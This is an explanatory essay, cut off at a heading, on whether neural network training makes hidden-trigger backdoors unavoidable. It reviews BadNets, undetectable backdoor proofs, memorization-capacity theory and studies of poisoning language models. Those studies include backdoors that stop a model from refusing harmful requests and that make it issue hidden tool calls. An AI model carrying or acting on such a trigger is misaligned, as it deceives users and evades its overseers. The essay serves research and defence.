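# Whether neural network learning makes hidden-trigger backdoors unavoidable

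## What a backdoor is and what "unavoidable" could mean

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch on a photograph, a phrase in a text or a date. On all other inputs the model behaves as its owner expects, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Researchers have studied backdoors in neural networks since 2017, mostly in classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as types of road sign. Some of them suspect that no one can fully fix this weakness. A neural network learns statistical patterns in data, and a trigger paired with a wrong answer is one more pattern. Whether this makes backdoors unavoidable depends a good deal on what "unavoidable" means.

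### How a network learns from examples

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, such as the pixel values of an image, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function $\phi$, so layer $i$ computes $a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$ from the previous layer's output, $a_{i-1}$. The last layer of a classifier produces a probability for each class, and the most probable class is the model's answer.

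Engineers do not normally choose the weights themselves. They start from random values and collect training examples, each an input $x$ with a label $z$. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the network's prediction $F_\Theta(x)$ lies from the label, where $\Theta$ stands for all the weights and constants together. Training is a search for the values that make the total loss small:

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\big)$$

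Engineers usually train a network by gradient descent, which means repeatedly calculating which small change in the weights would lower the loss fastest and making that change. Afterwards they measure accuracy on a validation set, the examples they kept out of training.

The training loss does not distinguish honest labels from malicious ones. If many training pictures show a yellow square and carry the label "speed limit", weights that respond to yellow squares by predicting "speed limit" lower the loss. A validation set of ordinary pictures contains no yellow squares, so a high score on it does not measure how the model responds to them.

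According to *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023), a model can learn both the clean relationship and the attacker's, provided it is expressive enough. A network's architecture defines a class of models, meaning all the functions that training could return by varying the weights. One standard measure of how expressive a class is, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

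A simple classifier can label points on a sheet of paper by drawing one straight line and calling one side positive. Three points that do not lie in a row have eight possible labellings, and a line can produce each of them. With four points, at least one labelling is always impossible. For example, no straight line can separate one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. The VC dimension of straight lines in the plane is therefore three. A line that has to separate two dense clouds of points also cannot make an exception for a few points in the middle of one cloud, and a backdoor is roughly that kind of exception. Networks with millions of weights are far less restricted in how they can label points.

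### The stop sign with a yellow square

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave the first full demonstration of a backdoor in deep learning. They imagined a user who lacks the computing power to train a network and hires someone else to do it. The user specifies the architecture and accepts the trained model if it scores well enough on a private validation set. A dishonest trainer would ideally attach a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first, but the user would notice the extra parts. The experiments tested whether a single network with the user's architecture could both perform the intended task and respond to the trigger.

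In the first experiment, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits, and the trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner that is otherwise always dark. The researchers added copies of training images with the pixel and a false label, a technique called data poisoning, and trained the network as usual. They tested all 90 combinations of true digit and false label. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered images did not receive the false label.

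The second experiment used photographs of American stop, speed limit and warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and the attacker wanted the model to classify stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), defines two measures of how well such an attack works. Clean accuracy is how often the model is right on inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is how often the trigger produces the attacker's chosen behaviour. An attacker wants both to be high and the poison fraction, the share of the training data under the attacker's control, to be low.

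| Trigger in the training data | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues report that the backdoor reduced clean accuracy by less than 1%. That holds for the yellow square and the flower but not for the bomb. The averages also hide a drop in accuracy on speed-limit signs, which occurred with every trigger and was 12 points with the bomb, so a user who checked each class separately might have become suspicious. The backdoor also worked outside the dataset. When the researchers stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the network labelled the photograph a speed limit with 95% confidence.

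Covering part of the sign explains only a small part of the sticker's effect. In a variant of the attack that aimed at any wrong label, the yellow square lowered the accuracy of an honestly trained network from 90.0% to 82.0%, while the backdoored network's accuracy fell to 1.3%. Training had built a sticker detector out of the same parts of the network that recognise signs. The team found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that extract visual features) that became active only when the sticker was present.

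The backdoor also partly survived retraining. When the team reused the network's feature-extracting layers in a classifier for Swedish signs, the new model classified 74.9% of clean images correctly and 61.6% of images with the trigger, a drop of about 13 points. The paper's abstract reports a larger drop of 25%, but the researchers got that only after amplifying the trigger neurons by hand, which also lowered accuracy on clean images.

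### Two meanings of "hidden"

In *BadNets* the trigger was hidden only from the user, who had just the finished model and did not know which pattern to try. Anyone with the training set could have found it, because every poisoned image showed the sticker in plain view and had a false label. Later attackers blended the trigger faintly into the image or warped the image slightly. This made the pattern hard for people to see, but it was still in the data.

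In the stronger sense, the trigger is absent even from the poisoned examples. A 2019 attack on image classifiers used poisoned images that looked natural and had correct labels. The attacker kept the trigger secret until the model was in use, then pasted it at a random place on a new image, and the model misclassified it. This can work because small changes to the poisoned images make the network's internal representations of them similar to those of images that carry the trigger. *Sleeper Agent* (2021) presented the first attack of this type that reliably works on networks trained from scratch. Searching the dataset for a repeated patch or wrong labels would not reveal these attacks.

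What the defender can examine also matters. With black-box access, a defender can only supply inputs to the model and look at its outputs. With white-box access, the defender can also read all the weights. Neither kind of access includes the training data. The user in *BadNets* had the weights but only ran a validation test, which is a black-box check.

### Where a trigger condition can enter

Poisoning the training data requires the least access of any way to plant a backdoor. An attacker can contribute to a public dataset without having access to the training run. Li and colleagues compare this with a dishonest training service, which can also alter the training procedure, and with a supplier of finished models, who can change everything except how the user handles inputs afterwards.

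Training also uses random numbers to set the initial weights and order the examples, and an attacker can tamper with these without changing the data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues, studies a trainer who follows the agreed procedure but draws the random weights from a subtly altered distribution. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* compares this to using a loaded die, except that nobody without the secret key can feasibly tell it from a fair one. Another group had already planted backdoors just by reordering the training data, according to *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), which maps the points where an attacker can insert a backdoor.

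An attacker who holds the finished network can edit its weights directly, which gives guarantees that poisoning does not. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that anyone can rewrite any network, adding one layer and keeping its size similar, so that it computes the same outputs but every loss function has zero gradient at the new weights. Further gradient descent, including any cleaning method that relies on it alone, then leaves the network unchanged.

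The last route is through the model's architecture or the software and hardware around it. Clifford and colleagues put their backdoor into the compiler, the program that translates a model into code for a given machine. The backdoor had a 100% attack success rate and no effect on clean inputs, and its text trigger was a pattern that never occurs in Wikipedia. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, calls such attacks the modern form of a classic trick by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, whose compiler secretly inserted a backdoor into the programs it translated. In *Evil from Within* (2023), a tampered accelerator chip runs a backdoored version of one chosen model while the model file stays clean. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026), tiny numerical differences between devices are enough to make a backdoor activate only on selected hardware. This is a borderline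 case under the definition, because the device serves as part of the trigger.

These attacks are serious, but they are poor evidence about whether learning makes backdoors unavoidable. A malicious compiler can corrupt a hand-written program just as well, as Thompson showed in 1984, so a perfect success rate in *ImpNet* doesn't show whether pattern-matching is to blame. Poisoned data does exploit how networks learn, and tampered randomness exploits how training begins.

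### The claim and the three questions inside it

The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 policy report from Harvard, makes the claim most bluntly. It says AI systems are open to attack "by virtue of the way they learn", and that the weakness is not a bug programmers can patch. It gives three reasons: the learned patterns are brittle, the data is the model's only source of knowledge, and nobody can properly audit what a network has learned. The report limits this claim to current methods and the foreseeable future.

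Researchers have made narrower versions of the argument. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to outlast adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that fool an honestly trained model. They regarded adversarial examples as bugs, but considered singling out inputs with a particular property to be "within the intended use case of a neural network". *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) proves for a very simple model that the ability to learn new features, which makes networks powerful, also lets an attacker succeed with a weaker trigger. *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning*, a 2022 article from the Institute for Advanced Study, calls undetectable backdoors "essentially inevitable". That wording is the article's own, and the theorem behind it, from Goldwasser's group, proves that a dishonest trainer can build such a backdoor, not that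 every model will have one.

These are different claims under one name, and each needs to be examined separately. Dependence on data concerns what an attacker can plant. Brittleness also affects models that no attacker has touched, and the difficulty of auditing concerns what a defender can find.

Not every learner can be given a backdoor, since a model that gives the same answer to every input has no trigger. Such a model is also useless, so the question is more useful when limited to learners that do their task well. The attacker should be limited too, to controlling a small fraction of the training data and leaving clean accuracy intact, because an attacker who writes the entire training set can teach a flexible enough model almost anything.

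*Does every trained model already contain one?* *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) proposes that "natural backdoors", triggers that nobody planted, are widespread, much as ordinary software has unintended security holes. Whether every model has one depends on what counts as a trigger. Any good classifier will change its answer if a large picture of a speed-limit sign is pasted over a stop sign, yet few would call that a backdoor. In Seddik and Seddik's model, a strong enough push towards the target class flips even a clean classifier without any poisoned data, and they explicitly do not count this as a backdoor. Every trained model trivially contains a backdoor unless the definition limits the trigger's size and requires one pattern to work on many inputs.

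Whether a backdoor can always be hidden from inspection depends on the defender's access (black-box or white-box) and computing power. The question can be settled mathematically for particular kinds of network. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* settled it for some simple ones, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) addresses deeper ones. But a backdoor that no one can find may still be removable. In Quanta Magazine, Or Zamir, one of Goldwasser's co-authors, compared this to using hand sanitiser, since people can clean their hands without knowing whether they are dirty.

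Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, a type of network could be very easy to poison even if a routine scan finds every planted backdoor. The answers also have different practical consequences. A company that controls its data, training run and hardware is safe if backdoors only exist when someone plants them, but it still has triggers to look for if training without tampering also produces them.

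## When a learning problem leaves room for a backdoor

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proves that, for an idealised learner, poisoned data can plant a backdoor if and only if the learner's class of models has room for an extra rule on top of the correct one. It is harder to say whether real networks could do without that room. The best-known argument that they could not is about learning rare cases, and it applies only partly to backdoors.

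### The attacker's task

In Manoj and Blum's setting, a correct rule $h^*$ labels every input positive or negative. From a fixed class of classifiers $\mathcal{H}$ that contains $h^*$, the learner picks one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. If all the data are clean, $h^*$ makes no mistakes.

A trigger is a patch function that changes an input but not its correct label, so $h^*(\mathrm{patch}(x)) = h^*(x)$. For example, a stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign. The change may be easy to see, but the definition rules out the trivial case of pasting a different sign over the stop sign.

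The attacker knows the correct rule and what normal data look like. They choose a patch and a target label, take $m$ normal inputs from the other class, patch them, give them the target label and add them to the training set. The attack succeeds if some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ fits the whole training set, including the poisoned examples, and the classifier the learner picks gives the target label to nearly all patched inputs from the other class. The attack must succeed however many clean examples the learner collects. With enough clean examples, the classifier is also accurate on clean inputs, so it passes validation.

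### A backdoor in two dimensions

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers $(x_1, x_2)$. Every clean input has $x_2 = 0$, and its label is the sign of $x_1$, so $(2, 0)$ is positive and $(-1, 0)$ is negative. The learner can use any straight line through the origin as its boundary. An attacker takes the positive input $(1, 0)$, sets $x_2$ to 5, and adds the point $(1, 5)$ to the training set, labeled negative.

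The rule $\mathrm{sign}(x_1 - 0.5\,x_2)$ fits all the training data. On the poisoned point, $x_1 - 0.5\,x_2 = 1 - 2.5 = -1.5$, so the rule outputs a negative label. Clean inputs have $x_2 = 0$, so the rule agrees with the correct one on all of them, and no test on clean inputs can distinguish the two. Setting $x_2$ to 5 also flips every other positive input with $x_1$ below 2.5. To flip larger inputs, the attacker can poison some of those as well, and the learner then needs a larger coefficient on $x_2$ to fit the data.

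Now suppose the clean data also vary in $x_2$ and include the point $(0.5, 3)$, correctly labeled positive. For a rule of the form $\mathrm{sign}(x_1 - c\,x_2)$, the poisoned point requires $c > 0.2$, while the new clean point requires $c < 0.167$. No line through the origin fits both, so the learner has to get at least one wrong.

With many such clean points, fitting the poison adds more training errors than it removes. If clean inputs are spread evenly over the square from −5 to 5 in both directions, even the smallest tilt that flips $(1, 5)$ mislabels about 5% of them, and the rule with $c = 0.5$ mislabels 12.5%. A learner that minimises its training errors will therefore not fit the poison unless the attacker controls roughly 5% of the training set. If it does fit the poison, the lost accuracy shows up in validation.

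The clean data help here only because they vary in the direction of the trigger. Clean data that never vary in that direction can make a backdoor stronger, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They trained a small network on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7, together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they added the patch to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. That figure rose to 60.5% when they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4, without the patch, to the training data.

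The same effect appeared in Qwen3-8B, a language model. After fine-tuning (further training) on 600 examples in which a user called Michael got archaic bird names as answers, the model took on a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its replies to Michael. When the training data also included 20,000 examples of other users getting modern bird names, the rate rose to 71.9%.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that because the task and the trigger always occur together in the poisoned examples, training can link the odd behaviour to either one, and tends to link it to the task. Clean examples of the same task would then rule out that link. Similarly, in the two-dimensional example, a learner trained only on the point $(1, 5)$ could fit it by reversing the meaning of $x_1$, but once it is also trained on $(2, 0)$ with the label "positive", it has to use $x_2$.

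### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum turn the idea of "room" into a number. Call a set of inputs irrelevant if clean data fall into it with probability zero, as with all points where $x_2 = 5$ in the first version of the example. A class of models can memorize $k$ irrelevant sets $X_1, \dots, X_k$, which must not overlap, if for every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$ it contains a classifier $\hat{h}$ with

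$$\hat{h}(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\hat{h}(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of clean data. The memorization capacity is the largest such $k$. It can never exceed the VC dimension, which does not require the class to stay correct on clean data as well. In the two-dimensional example the capacity is one when all clean data lie on the line $x_2 = 0$, and zero when they fill the square.

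The theorem is that a successful attack exists exactly when the class can memorize at least one set that the attacker's patches can produce. One direction of the proof starts from the spare capacity. If the class has it, some classifier fits both the clean and the poisoned examples, so the learner ends up with a classifier that makes no training errors. Standard results on sample size then guarantee that a classifier that fits enough poisoned examples also gives the target label to most patched inputs it has not seen. A number of examples proportional to

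$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

is enough, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs that may fail to flip and $\delta$ is the chance that the whole attack fails. The size of the clean dataset does not appear in this formula. With a capacity of $k$, the attacker can plant $k$ different triggers at once.

For the other direction, suppose the attack works to any desired precision. The patched inputs must have probability zero under the clean data, since otherwise the backdoor would cause errors that a precise enough test would detect. The correct rule gives these inputs one label and the backdoored classifier gives them the other. The class therefore contains classifiers that label them either way without losing accuracy, so its capacity is at least one.

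The words "to any desired precision" weaken the result for defenders. A capacity of zero rules out backdoors that don't reduce clean accuracy, but a real attacker can accept a small drop, and some of the backdoors in *BadNets* did reduce it. In the square example the drop was about 5%, which is high. If only one clean input in a million had a value of $x_2$ far from zero, the capacity could still be zero and the drop would be negligible. Seddik and Seddik point out that the theorem also does not describe how a larger poison fraction could make up for a weaker trigger.

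Attackers cannot rely on an idealised learner that always finds the classifier with the fewest training errors, because gradient descent does not guarantee this. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that any procedure that plants a trigger rule purely through the labels of poisoned data has in effect learned that rule from examples. Poisoning therefore cannot plant a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn, even when the network has room for it. In Kaneko's experiments, language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters learned a rule that depended on one secret position in the text, but never did better than chance on a rule built on a hard problem from cryptography. This limits attackers little, since triggers such as stickers and phrases are easy to learn.

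### Why high-dimensional data leave so much room

Most real inputs have thousands of dimensions, and the data vary more along some than others. Manoj and Blum consider $d$-dimensional inputs whose clean examples all lie in a flat $s$-dimensional subspace, just as the clean points above lay on a line in the plane. A linear classifier then has a memorization capacity of at least $d - s$. If the inputs have 10,000 dimensions and the clean examples lie in a 100-dimensional subspace, an attacker has room for at least 9,900 triggers.

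The attacker doesn't need to know which dimensions are free, because a random direction works as a trigger with high probability if $d$ is large enough. The part of a random unit vector that lies inside the data's subspace typically has length $\sqrt{s/d}$, which is 0.1 in this case. If this length is smaller than the margin $\gamma$, the distance between the clean inputs and the boundary, the patch does not change any correct label. The rest of the vector points in directions in which clean data have no component, so the learner can attach the false label to them. The proof requires $d$ to be at least a constant times $s \log(s/\delta)/\gamma^2$.

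Real data seldom lie exactly in a subspace, but the same geometry seems to apply more strongly the closer they come to it. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* finds that the best trigger points in the direction in which the density of clean data falls fastest. If the data do lie in a subspace, an arbitrarily small trigger is enough. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) similarly prove that the most damaging trigger direction for linear models trained with squared loss is the one in which clean data vary least. They observed the same tendency in ResNet-18, a standard image network, on two classes of small photographs.

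Flynn and colleagues also show that, when the trigger used after training has a fixed strength, attack success first rises and then falls as the attacker makes the training trigger stronger. The paper's title refers to this result. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the attacker trains with the point $(1, 50)$ instead of $(1, 5)$. A coefficient on $x_2$ just above 0.02 is then enough to fit it. If the trigger used after training still sets $x_2$ to only 5, it shifts the score by about 0.1 and flips almost no predictions.

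### Problems with no room, and a limit that exposes the poison

The square is a special case of a result by Manoj and Blum. If clean data fill a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes, and the learner can only use flat boundaries through the origin, the memorization capacity is zero. Any other boundary would misclassify the clean inputs in some wedge of the region, so the learner cannot learn a backdoor without losing accuracy on clean data.

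Filling the space with clean data does not rule out a backdoor if the class of models is more flexible. In another of the paper's examples, the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct label switches $s$ times, and the learner may use up to $d$ switches. It can use two spare switches to relabel a single number, which doesn't reduce accuracy because any one exact number has probability zero. The capacity is therefore at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down. A trigger that has to turn every input into one exact number is hardly practical, but an attacker could instead relabel a very short interval with very little loss of accuracy.

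The learner can also rule out some backdoors by limiting the size of its weights. Manoj and Blum consider a linear classifier with weights $w$ that must score every positive input at 1 or more and every negative one at −1 or less. Suppose the learner knows the margin $\gamma$ of the clean data and keeps the length of $w$ at or below $1/\gamma$, and the trigger is no longer than $\gamma$. A successful trigger must move an input's score from −1 to 1, a change of 2. A trigger of length $\gamma$ can do this only if $w$ has length at least $2/\gamma$, which is twice the limit. With enough poisoned examples, the learner therefore cannot bring its training error to zero, which shows that something is wrong with the data.

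This method doesn't identify the bad examples. Manoj and Blum show that, under further assumptions, filtering them out is about as hard as learning a backdoor-proof classifier. The method also needs the margin of the clean data, which someone holding a poisoned dataset may not know. The theorem covers only small triggers, and a sticker on a stop sign could easily be too large.

### Trying to remove the spare capacity

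Deep networks appear to have plenty of room for a backdoor. Standard training can fit more than 90% of the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, even when the labels are random. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that language models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could store roughly 450 megabytes, while a trigger phrase and a fixed reply take up less than a kilobyte. This suggests that making a useful model somewhat smaller would still leave room for a backdoor, although storage capacity is not the same quantity as Manoj and Blum's capacity.

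Measurements across model sizes support the same conclusion. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a backdoor that caused misclassification worked at or near 100% of the time in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, and also worked well at 70 billion. It worked only 2 to 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B, but that model was the most susceptible to a backdoor that stopped it from refusing requests. Even the smallest models had enough capacity to learn a backdoor, and something other than size determined which backdoors took hold.

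A more targeted approach is to look for the parts of a network that do no useful work. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reasoned that a successful backdoor must use spare learning capacity, and removed the neurons that were least active on clean inputs. The attacks it tested broke down after it pruned 68% to 82% of the neurons, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed close to the original. The paper also noted that an attacker who expects pruning can design around it.

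A backdoor does not always need idle neurons. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) planted backdoors in spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses, using poisoned examples with correct labels. Pruning the networks until clean accuracy had dropped by four points did not reliably reduce the attack success rate. The trigger had ended up in neurons that also did normal work. Manoj and Blum define capacity for a class of models and a data distribution, and their theorem does not imply that this capacity sits in a separate group of idle neurons.

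### Does learning rare cases require the same capacity?

Reducing what a model can memorize may also make it worse at its job. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, starts from the fact that image and text data have a long tail, with a few common types of example and very many rare ones. A training set may contain just one photograph of a bus seen from directly above. He defines how far a model has memorized the label of example $i$ as

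$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i) = y_i],$$

where $A(S)$ is the outcome of training on the whole dataset $S$, and $A(S^{\setminus i})$ is the outcome when that example is missing. The value is high if the model gets the example right only because it saw it in training.

Suppose the dataset has $n$ examples and buses photographed from above make up about one in $n$ of all inputs. Memorizing the single photograph of such a bus probably improves the model's accuracy on all of them. If the photograph is instead an outlier that will never recur, memorizing it doesn't improve accuracy on future inputs. The learner cannot distinguish these cases from one example, so it has to memorize outliers too if it is to avoid missing useful rare types.

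Feldman also calculates how much a learner's error increases if it does not fit examples that are the only one of their type. If 50,000 examples are drawn from 50,000 types, and the frequency of the $i$-th most common type is proportional to $1/i$, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their type. A learner that fails to fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible. As supporting evidence, he cites training methods that protect privacy by limiting the influence of any single example. On photographs of house numbers, one such method reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the same model without the protection.

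Later work mostly supports him. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) also argues that private training harms atypical examples because they depend on memorization, and *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of features. But a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how far the proofs apply to typical datasets.

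Part of the argument also applies to backdoors. A learner that treats one odd photograph as a genuine rare type will do the same with an attacker's photograph, because it cannot tell from a single example who made it. But Feldman's result does not prove that good learners need the memorization capacity in Manoj and Blum's theorem. His basic model has a finite list of possible inputs, and if each has some chance of occurring, no set of inputs is irrelevant. The memorization capacity is then zero, even for a learner that can assign any label to any input and has to memorize the rare ones to do well. An attacker could still relabel a rare input, which would lower accuracy by about $1/n$, too little for anyone to notice.

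A typical backdoor also looks different from a rare case. The attacker repeats the trigger over many examples, so the model would still learn the same rule if one of them were missing. By Feldman's definition, the model has hardly memorized any of them. Poisoned examples also tend to be easy to learn. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that networks generally learn them more easily than clean ones, and uses this difference to identify them. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a side branch to the network to absorb the backdoor during training, and the branch absorbs it faster when the poison fraction is higher.

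General limits on memorization may therefore reduce memorization of rare examples but leave a backdoor intact. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) compared several methods on a model trained for a mathematical task. Spectral regularisation, which penalises weights that strongly amplify their inputs, cut the share of noisy examples that the model had memorized from 34.55% to 0.17%. The corresponding figure for the backdoor rose from 99.44% to 99.89%. This result comes from one small model, but it fits the idea that a network needs more flexibility to memorize rare examples than to learn a repeated trigger.

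Restricting what a model can newly learn seems more promising. Low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning, freezes a model's weights and learns only a correction to each weight matrix, built from two much thinner matrices. The rank is the width of these thin matrices, and a lower rank allows fewer kinds of change. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, fine-tuned a language model on poisoned text and found that low-rank adaptation resisted backdoors better than full fine-tuning on most tasks, by up to 30%. Raising the rank mostly helped the attacker on these tasks, because it weakened the resistance but left performance on clean data about the same.

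The restriction also has drawbacks. When Liang and colleagues flipped labels at random instead of planting a trigger, models with a low rank lost more accuracy than fully fine-tuned ones. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) found that low-rank adaptation is also poor at erasing a backdoor already in the model, because it does not change the weights enough to remove what the model learned earlier.

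## How few poisoned examples are enough

Manoj and Blum's formula for the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs does not include the size of the clean dataset, but researchers who poisoned language models tended to measure the poison as a percentage of the training data. If a backdoor needs 0.1% of the training text, a large model is hard to attack because most attackers could not publish that much. If a backdoor needs a fixed number of documents, a larger training set only gives the attacker more places to put them. Experiments so far suggest that simple backdoors need a fixed number of documents.

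### 250 documents

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast collection of text, much of it from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They followed a common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, so the smallest model was trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. With three random seeds for each combination, they trained 72 models in total.

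Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (a fixed string) and then random tokens. A model with the backdoor writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

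With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The backdoor worked just as well in the largest model, even though the poisoned fraction was about 22 times smaller. If success depended on that fraction, the largest model would have needed about 22 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

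The title's "near-constant" is a fair description. At every model size, 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 succeeded, so the number needed could differ between models by a factor of up to 2.5. That rules out growth in proportion to the dataset but not slow growth. Measurements during training narrow this range somewhat, because models of different sizes learned the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents. These numbers were closest in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

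### Why clean data does so little to dilute the poison

One possible reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the larger amount of clean text. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the backdoor also worked about equally well when Souly and colleagues kept the model the same and changed the amount of clean text fourfold.

A simpler reason is that most clean text is unrelated to the trigger. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, adding more clean points with $x_2 = 0$ would not remove the attacker's rule. Similarly, training on text that never contains the trigger does little to change what the model writes after the trigger.

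Training on clean text can weaken a backdoor, however. In a second set of experiments, the team resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poison fraction from 0.1% to 5% and again found that attack success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they continued training on clean text alone, the attack success rate slowly declined.

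The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how they are spread across training batches. Gradient descent processes examples in batches and updates the weights once per batch. When the researchers packed many poisoned examples into each batch, it took more of them to plant the backdoor. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, however many poisoned examples each update uses. In one test, four batches containing only poisoned examples, about 4,000 examples in total, were enough to plant the backdoor, whether the model was a quarter, half or almost all of the way through its normal pretraining.

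The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The team used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. The attack success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, mattered much more than dataset size. Raising it 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

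In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the planted backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. For these runs the researchers fitted a formula,

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86 \, n^{-0.86^{\,p}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the fine-tuning dataset and $p$ is the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, an attack success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when $n$ is 100,000. The number grows roughly as $\log \log n$, which is barely at all. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

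The Llama experiment is also an easier case for the attacker than its dataset sizes suggest. For every poisoned example, the researchers included one harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. All the additional clean data consisted of harmless requests, so the examples that most directly contradict the backdoor never outnumbered the poisoned ones. The German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo is better evidence because its clean data consisted of the same kind of questions as the poisoned data, answered in English.

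### Different behaviours need different numbers

The number of poisoned examples needed varies, and can be well above 250. *SilentCall* (2026) planted a backdoor that makes a model issue hidden calls to software tools, and varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples over 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. It counted a backdoor as installed if the attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, even when they made up close to half of the dataset, and installation became common only from about 1,000. Near the threshold, whether the backdoor was installed depended on the random seed.

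The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data, but this backdoor needed at least ten times as many as the German one did in GPT-3.5-turbo. The models, training settings and success thresholds also differed, so the difference in behaviour may not explain the whole gap. In *SilentCall*, clean data taught the model not to show the behaviour without the trigger, so an attacker who added more poisoned data than there was clean data would have exposed the backdoor.

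The gibberish backdoor is about as simple as a backdoor can be. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The largest model had 13 billion parameters. The study did not settle whether backdoors from pretraining would survive the full training that turns a model into an assistant.

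### A neuron that learns to detect the trigger

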